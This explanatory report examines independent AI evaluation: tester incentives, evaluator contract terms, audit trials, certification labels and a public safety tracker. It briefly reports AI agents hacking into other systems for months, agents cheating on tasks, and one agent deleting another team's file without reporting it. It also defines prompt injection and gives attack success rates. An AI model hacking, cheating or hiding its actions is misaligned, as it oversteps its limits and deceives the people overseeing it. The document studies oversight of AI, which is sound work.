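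This agreement has some value because the biological and chemical testers worked through scenarios, while part of Google's in-house testing used multiple-choice questions. But the report does not name the testers, who worked with an earlier version of the model. Google relied on its in-house tests to conclude that the final version was not materially more capable. Outsiders cannot tell whether the testers searched thoroughly and found no gap, or spent a few days on questions Google had already covered.

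In its safety framework, which Google DeepMind last revised in April 2026, Google promises to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate". This wording lets Google decide when to involve them, unless a law or contract requires it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the card for Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October 2026. According to thezvi, the card has 14 pages, and the separate safety report has 217, with many scores that are hard to interpret. Google states in the model card that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but this doesn't show whether the exercise led Google to change a test.

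### From many tests to a shared standard

A company that improves its own tests helps only its own products. Singapore's pilot let 16 testing firms share what they learned, but they found it hard to compare results. Participants told AI Verify Foundation that they wanted standards for every stage of testing, from choosing which risks to test to interpreting scores, so that two testers of the same system would reach the same result. Yifan Jia of AIDX wanted standard ways to assess accuracy and safety across different tools and vendors, and Miguel Fernandes of Resaro suggested formal accreditation for testers.

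Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority responded with a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications, and opened it for consultation. The kit initially covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. The foundation planned to add the kit and the lessons of the pilot to its open-source testing toolkit, which would let deployers run some of the checks without hiring a firm.

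These four risks match much of what the pilot tested, but a general kit cannot supply the rules specific to one use. A property company or an airport, for example, could not use SoftServe's program of colonoscopy guidelines. A deployer that ran only the four standard checks could meet the shared standard and still miss the most serious fault in its product.

Government testing institutes have gone through a similar process since their 2024 exercise, in which they got different scores for the same model. In July 2026 their network, which now has ten members, completed its first guidance on good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its four parts:

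- how to define the purpose of a test and choose a benchmark that fits it
- how to make results comparable, with attention to the settings that produce the answers and the criteria that score them
- how to keep improving the way testers draw out a model's abilities
- how to run a test, keep records and find errors

The guidance complements a publication by NIST, the American standards agency, and gives more advice to third-party evaluators. Its part on comparable results covers the kind of choices that made the scores differ in 2024. The guidance may help two outside testers reach the same result, and a company that follows it in-house could more easily compare its own results with theirs.

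The network is still discussing how to test finished products. A paper from Singapore's institute on testing whole AI systems covers realistic test environments, representative data, and measures of both the outcome and how the system reached it, but it is not yet an agreed standard. A French paper advises testers with little time to first identify which results would change someone's decision, and to start with light tests before committing to deeper ones.

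A shared standard can also make tests less useful over time if everyone publishes their questions, because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Canada's institute therefore recommends "selective disclosure", in which testers explain their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material such as cybersecurity questions and successful attacks. This protects the tests but prevents other testers from repeating them exactly.

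The network's four-part guidance covers how evaluators work, not what developers do with the results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how companies should disclose the results of outside assessments or act on them. Ahmad and colleagues (2024) wrote that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers.

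A rule could require a company to list every recommendation it received, what it did about each one and why. OpenAI's appendix on gpt-oss comes close, but it leaves out eight recommendations.

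## Payment, choice of tester and control over publication

The company under test usually chooses the tester, grants access and reads the report before anyone else. It often pays the tester too. Under these conditions, even an honest tester can publish a milder report than it otherwise would.

### How honest testers come to soften their findings

The choice of tester can affect the result. Suppose three honest firms offer to test a bank's chatbot. One counts every wrong figure as a failure and reports a failure rate of 8%. Another ignores rounding errors and reports 5%. The third counts only mistakes that would cost a customer money and reports 2%. All three methods are defensible. If the bank knows the firms' habits and hires the third, it can publish a rate of 2% without anyone lying. If other banks do the same, the stricter firms lose business, even though no tester has changed its method.

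Hoping to be invited back can also affect how evaluators word their reports. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

METR and Redwood Research have said that such a concern influenced them. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI let three of their researchers investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. After OpenAI commented on their report, the researchers edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from confidential details that OpenAI redacted. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, The Indian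 Express reports. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so refusing money doesn't free a tester from this pressure as long as the company decides whether to invite it again.

OpenAI also limited that investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been hacking through various systems for two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth. The researchers had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, and they got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. Testers can report everything they find within such limits and still give readers a partial account.

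Closeness to a client may bias a tester's judgement even when the tester is not trying to please anyone. Psychologists led by Max Bazerman have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) similarly worry that financial incentives could bias the results of private companies that write and run tests of language models, even when those companies act in good faith. These arguments explain how bias could arise, but measuring it requires comparing auditors' reports with the truth.

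### The Gujarat experiment

Economists studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Safeguards included a limit of three consecutive years with the same audit firm, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200 at the time. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

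Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on an alternative. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. The others kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept it.
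- **Pooled pay.** A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

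Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. When researchers compared the reports with re-checks, they found that 29% wrongly showed a factory within the limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, which damages the lungs, but 59% actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each of these firms' work under the two systems. This suggests that the new system changed how auditors behaved rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

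Factories in the group with the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts. Changing who chose and paid the auditor therefore improved a real-world outcome, and this kind of evidence is missing for generative AI.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. If re-checks were the only change, auditors who wanted the factory to hire them again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover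 the cost of measuring.

### What carries over to AI testing

The same incentive exists wherever the company being tested chooses and pays the tester and can drop it next time. Fees too low for the work are a problem there too, because a tester with a small fee or only four days may have to rely on what the company tells it.

Re-checks would be fairly easy to copy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an outside tester's results on the same version of the product. If a tester had shaded ten results, and a re-check always exposed shading, the chance of catching at least one would be

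1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Paying testers from a shared fund and assigning them at random would also suit finished applications, since many of the firms in Singapore's pilot could test a customer chatbot. A programme like Singapore's sandbox could do both and have a different firm repeat a sample of the tests, which would reproduce much of the Gujarat design.

Biased testing is harder to detect for frontier models than for pollution. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, so a large gap between an audit and its re-check suggests a bad audit. Honest testers can get very different results from the same AI model, as the government institutes did in 2024, so a second team would need the first team's exact settings before it could treat a difference as a sign of bias.

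Auditors in Gujarat wrote down false numbers, but a biased evaluator of a frontier model is more likely to accept a narrow question, leave out an awkward detail or use gentler wording. Rerunning the tests would catch none of these. A reviewer would have to compare the final report with the drafts and with the evidence the tester saw, much of which is confidential.

Gujarat's regulator could also fine a polluting factory or cut off its water and electricity, so factories had reason to care about more truthful audits. No American regulator has equivalent power to penalize an AI developer based on an outside evaluation. More truthful reports on AI products might change little unless customers, investors or the press reacted to them.

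Finally, the lottery needs enough auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms worked on the audits in the first year, and auditors offered more capacity than the new system needed. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together named only six organisations as evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Accenture. Their specialities differ too much for a company to swap one for another at random.

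### What the contracts let testers publish

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. A tester may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but must first submit the text and get OpenAI's written approval. The contracts define confidential information broadly, including unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the tester produces or discovers by using them. The contract terms are confidential too. One excerpt exempts results from a version that OpenAI has released to the public, so a tester may be freer to report unfavorable results after the launch, when they can no longer affect the decision to release the model.

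OpenAI says it reviews assessors' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results, which rules out the most direct incentive for leniency, a fee for a good report. Assessors could still be lenient in the hope of winning another contract. The prospect of repeat business was one reason for auditors in Gujarat to be lenient.

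In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI then endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

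On 15 October Anthropic announced terms for three levels of evaluator. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes them, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms that Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI a month later in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026):

| Arrangement | What the company can do | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
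| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Approve or refuse any publication | Publish work that OpenAI has approved |
| Anthropic, first level (SecureBio) | Approve or refuse any publication | Ask for wider rights later |
| Anthropic, second level | Require certain redactions | Publish without approval and dispute the redactions |
| Anthropic, third level (METR) | Require certain redactions | The same, with access like an employee's |
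| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how the redactions affect its conclusions |

SecureBio does not let developers remove unfavourable results, but Anthropic could decline to approve the whole report, and the rule gives SecureBio little protection against that.

### METR inside Anthropic

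Six METR staff members now have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories.

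In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or competitors. So it shows the information to evaluators, who then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. Anthropic compares this to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot ask them to leave.

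A report METR published on 5 November shows how much redaction can matter even without a veto. Under an earlier arrangement, METR had spent about eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It concluded that they were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than it should.

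Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended them by arguing that a full account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. The argument is reasonable, but a company could use it to hide almost any important detail about its research, and readers cannot judge how far it applies to a passage they cannot see.

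METR seems to have been willing to criticize its host, Anthropic. It also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and wrote that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a tester concerned mainly with pleasing its client would probably have left that criticism out.

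### What OpenAI allowed in November

OpenAI's agreements with four assessors drew more criticism. Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but finds that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo's six-person team can spend four months inside the company, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

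If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because staff can point out what outsiders are missing. In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the outside teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

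OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list. Some restrictions may be sensible in a first trial. But an assessor most needs to hear from employees who know of a problem that their managers would rather keep quiet, and the approved list means those employees can't approach the assessor without alerting the company.

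### Paying Accenture, and the case for a common fund

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was paid. On 18 September 2026 the company announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

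Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, when announcing the arrangement, Anthropic said the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources" but that it was paying now because the work was important and urgent. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive, so Accenture may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may add other evaluators.

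The fee may be a smaller problem than Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture earns money by bringing Claude to its clients, so a damning report could hurt its own sales. However, Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which a small testing firm might not be.

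On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published the open letter on minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. More than 100 others have since signed it. The signatories wrote that evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, should have no "other significant commercial business with them", and should accept no reward that depends on their findings. By this standard Accenture does not look independent of Anthropic. But the signatories do not rule out a fixed fee from the company under test, so their conditions are weaker than those of the Gujarat trial.

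A common fund would break the link between a tester's income and any one company. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their spending on AI, for example, and the fund could pay testers a fixed rate. Separate rules would still be needed on who chooses the testers, what they may see and what they may publish. If the largest developers ran the fund, they would gain collective power over the testers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. In Gujarat, the researchers who ran the trial raised the money and assigned auditors to factories at random, and neither the factories nor the auditors had a say.

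### Ties without payment

METR is funded by donations, but companies also give it free access to their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering. According to The Straits Times, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, and METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

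A tester can have ties to a company without being paid by it. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which in 2022 received grants recommended by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who jointly led Open Philanthropy at the time, is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. Bak-Coleman also reported job talks with Anthropic during a METR assessment, which are a more direct tie. Friendship and career hopes could make a tester lenient with one company, or harsh with its competitors, which METR also tests.

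Disclosing such ties lets readers take them into account. Eliminating them would be hard because few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of those who do learned at an AI company or hope to work at one. METR's founder, for example, previously worked at OpenAI. Barring anyone with past ties would exclude many of the best testers, and those who remained might miss more faults.

Some of the companies' proposals would make the shortage worse. The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. Each evaluator would then depend more heavily on a single developer. A shorter ban on taking a job with a company after evaluating it would deal with the conflict that Bak-Coleman described and exclude fewer experts.

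Testers can have close ties to the companies they assess. According to Mowshowitz, citing a news report, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. This could make OpenAI's models safer, but it resembles contract work more than an independent check.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

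Outside testers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

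The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

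Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing what a safety researcher ought to do, especially if the company has not said clearly what staff may tell an evaluator. Outsiders have not seen the investigation, so they cannot settle the matter. Whichever account is right, some other employees may now tell the next evaluator less. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. The signatories of the September letter had already asked for protection from retaliation.

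### What happened when New York required audits

Every arrangement so far depends on the company's consent, but New York City has made testing compulsory for a different kind of AI product. Under its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses automated software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

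The city's rules exclude auditors who helped build or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker. The employer or the maker still picks and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to job applicants from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An employer without a report may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell which explanation is true.

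Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also stop using the tool, or conclude that the law did not cover it, and publish nothing. In that case the published audits would look good even if every auditor had done honest work.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. As in Gujarat, a second check by people with a different employer produced very different results.

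The department had relied largely on complaints, and it received two in the law's first two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software that the employer never mentioned, so employers that ignored the duty to give notice were also the least likely to attract complaints. A legal duty to test frontier models would have the same problem if developers decided which models it covered and the regulator waited for someone outside the company to notice a missing report.

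## What test results and certificates do to users' trust

Most people who rely on an AI product will never read its test reports. They may see only a label, a certificate or a place in a ranking. These are useful if they lead people to rely more on good products and less on bad ones. If bad products can get them too, people may rely on those products more than they would have otherwise.

### Experiments with labels

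Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, a sample chosen to match the Swiss census. Participants read about six uses of AI, three with high stakes (medical diagnosis, hiring and loan approval) and three with low stakes (music recommendations, route planning and price comparison). The researchers compared each person's answers with and without a certification label. The label significantly increased trust and willingness to use the AI in both groups of scenarios, and more strongly when the stakes were high.

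The researchers used the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss label for digital services. To earn it, a company must pass an outside audit against 35 criteria and fix any failings. The label lasts three years, with two audits during that time. Twenty criteria cover security and data protection, nine cover reliability and six cover fair treatment of users. One reliability criterion, for example, requires the provider to do what is needed to keep the service running. Judging by such criteria, a diagnostic tool that encrypted its data and stayed online might earn the label even if it often missed a disease. Interviewees said that labels could ease their worries about privacy, but worries about how well the AI worked were harder to address. The label still raised trust in the high-stakes scenarios, which included diagnosis.

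*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, some participants saw a label and others did not. The researchers recruited people through social media and direct messages, and excluded 38 who failed an attention check. The remaining 128 had an average age of 28, and about two-thirds lived in Germany. A sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, conventionally about half a standard deviation. Small studies like this tend to miss weaker effects and overstate the ones they find, but the second experiment replicated the result.

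The label increased people's confidence in the AI's competence, their emotional trust in it and their intention to use it. Confidence in its competence explained most of the effect on intention. Labels that listed principles of trustworthy AI worked better than plain ones. In the third experiment, people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled systems less. That is useful if the unlabelled systems are worse, but a small hospital that cannot afford an audit would lose trust even if its product is sound.

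People also care who does the checking. In a survey experiment with 3,002 participants, respondents rewarded firms for having their AI audited, but valued a company's audit of itself less than an outside one. The interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) were more divided. One wanted a central issuer so that companies could not invent their own labels. Others liked self-certification as long as they could read the criteria and check the product themselves. One interviewee distinguished between trusting AI in general and trusting what a label says about a model's performance.

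Neither Scharowski and colleagues nor de Almeida and colleagues varied the real quality of a product. They measured whether a label changes trust, but not whether it brings trust closer to the right level. To find that out, researchers could give people advice from two assistants, one accurate and one not, and record how often they follow it. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

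| Labels | Follow the accurate assistant | Follow the inaccurate assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| On both | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| On the accurate one only | 65% | 40% | +25 points |
| On the inaccurate one only | 40% | 65% | −25 points |

The label is equally persuasive in the last three rows but helps people only in the third, so its value to users depends on which products get it.

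### When the worse websites carried the seal

Certificates can attract companies with poor products, which may gain more from a certificate than companies that customers already trust. Economists call this adverse selection, where the people keenest to accept an offer are often those the other side would least like to have, such as bad drivers who want more car insurance.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this pattern among websites. Companies could pay for a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, and display it where customers entered their details. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers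 to check for spyware.

| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman found that 0.17% of trustworthy sites (874 of 516,183) had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites (50 of 13,198). A well-informed visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less. The pattern held when he allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads.

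One objection to the comparison is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe tested for different things. For example, a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that users took TRUSTe's seal as a general sign of good conduct and that SiteAdvisor measured what they cared about.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change its site or policies first. Both the finding and the reply could be right. If the worst sites are the most likely to apply, a certifier can improve every site it certifies and still end up with a group that is worse than average. An AI certificate could likewise lead to real repairs and still mislead buyers.

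Lax checking made the problem worse. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and had revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything. One certified company made advertising software known to install itself without consent. TRUSTe also earned a fee only when it certified a site.

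The seal became less reliable as it spread. In January 1998 it had 28 holders, none of them untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were untrustworthy. He had no record of sites' earlier behavior, so he assumed it was the same as when he measured it. His explanation is that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and less scrupulous companies could profit from it while users were slow to notice.

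BBBOnLine, the rival issuer, checked sites in more detail, and its members did better than the average site. But with only three untrustworthy sites among 287, the difference was not statistically significant. The stricter scheme also struggled to grow. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones.

A seal with a poor reputation can also hurt honest companies. In an online experiment with 757 people, unreliable seals and issuers that lacked credibility made participants sceptical, and those who were sceptical mistrusted the provider more and felt less protected.

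### Preventing adverse selection among AI certificates

Certificates for AI products could easily follow the same path. Buyers cannot see how good a product is, companies choose whether to apply, and the applicant usually pays. A toymaker whose chatbot has just caused a scandal has more to gain from a certificate than a competitor with no complaints against it. If the test is cheap to pass and checks documents instead of the chatbot's behaviour, the toymaker may be among the first to apply.

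A law requiring every product of a certain kind to take the test would remove the choice of whether to apply. Without such a law, issuers could publish refusals and withdrawals as well as successes, so that a company that failed one test could not quietly move to an easier one. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for careless mistakes and publishing complaints about the sites they had approved. Researchers could repeat his comparison for AI by testing a sample of certified and uncertified chatbots every year. If the certified ones did no better, buyers would know to ignore the certificate.

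*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification that tests deployed systems as well as models. Because companies can gain influence over certifiers, it also calls for public oversight and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. It adds that certification has value only if the surrounding institutions give it weight in commercial decisions.

Brundage and colleagues want a body, modeled on the US regulator of accounting firms, that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the conditions they were based on change, whereas a certificate may stay valid for years.

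### Accredited testers and insured agents

On 18 May 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which will recognise competent outside testers and set out what good testing involves. According to AI Verify Foundation, six companies have shown interest, including the testing firms AIDX, Knovel Engineering, Resaro and Vulcan.

Accreditation can help a deployer choose a tester when it cannot judge testers itself. Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said that accreditation lets firms prove their competence, independence and consistent methods. April Chin of Resaro went further, saying that it brings independent evidence about how a product was built and how it will perform in the real world. A good tester might produce such evidence, but accreditation does not evaluate any product. An accredited firm could find that a chatbot is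 wrong a third of the time, and the chatbot's owner could still truthfully say that an accredited firm had tested it. A buyer would have to ask for the result unless the owner published it.

The AI Underwriting Company is behind AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that it links to insurance. Unlike accreditation of testers, the certificate shows a buyer that the agent itself met a set of requirements when it was assessed. The buyer still needs to know what those requirements were, which version the assessor tested and how much the agent has changed since.

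The link to insurance could give a certifier a reason to be strict. Suppose an insurer charges $20,000 a year to cover a customer service agent against claims of $500,000. If a good agent has a 2% chance of causing such a claim in a year, the insurer expects to pay out $10,000 and make a profit. If a bad agent has a 10% chance, the insurer expects to pay out $50,000 and lose $30,000. TRUSTe faced no such loss, and its terms even prohibited users from relying on its certificates.

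Insurance makes a certificate more trustworthy only if whoever issues the certificate also loses money when the agent fails. Even then, the insurer has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses its policy covers. An agent that gives thousands of customers slightly wrong answers may never cause a claim. A low limit on payouts would also weaken the insurer's incentive, and an insured deployer may become less careful. The chance of a claim is also hard to estimate because there is little experience to draw on and agents change quickly.

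Insurers have been asking regulators about excluding AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly and to require explicit cover for AI risks when buying from frontier companies. Two of the paper's many contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit from such a requirement. Pratt suggests that insurance may have done poorly in the Glasgow poll because respondents understood it less well or thought it less effective.

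### Published scores instead of a pass mark

A certificate shows only that a product passed a test, so buyers cannot tell whether it barely passed or did very well. Published scores show the difference. They can also avoid adverse selection if the tester chooses the products, because a company cannot stay out of the comparison by not applying.

Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, launched such a comparison on 1 December 2026. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker has 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, or cheating. That benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

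| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches the best Gemini 4 model. But the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

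Even a low cheating rate can matter in daily use. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such temptations "many times a day in ordinary work". If agents faced 20 a day and cheated at the same rates as in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once every six days, Opus 5.5 on most days and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 13 times a day. Buyers can use the ranking to find the best model, but they still have to decide whether its cheating rate is acceptable.

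How models rank also depends on the risk. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers given 15 tries succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, the best result, and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A company whose agent reads messages from strangers might reasonably prefer Gemini 4 Argon to a model that cheats less.

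Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's own model scored poorly, which is some evidence that the partnership did not bias the scores in Nvidia's favor.

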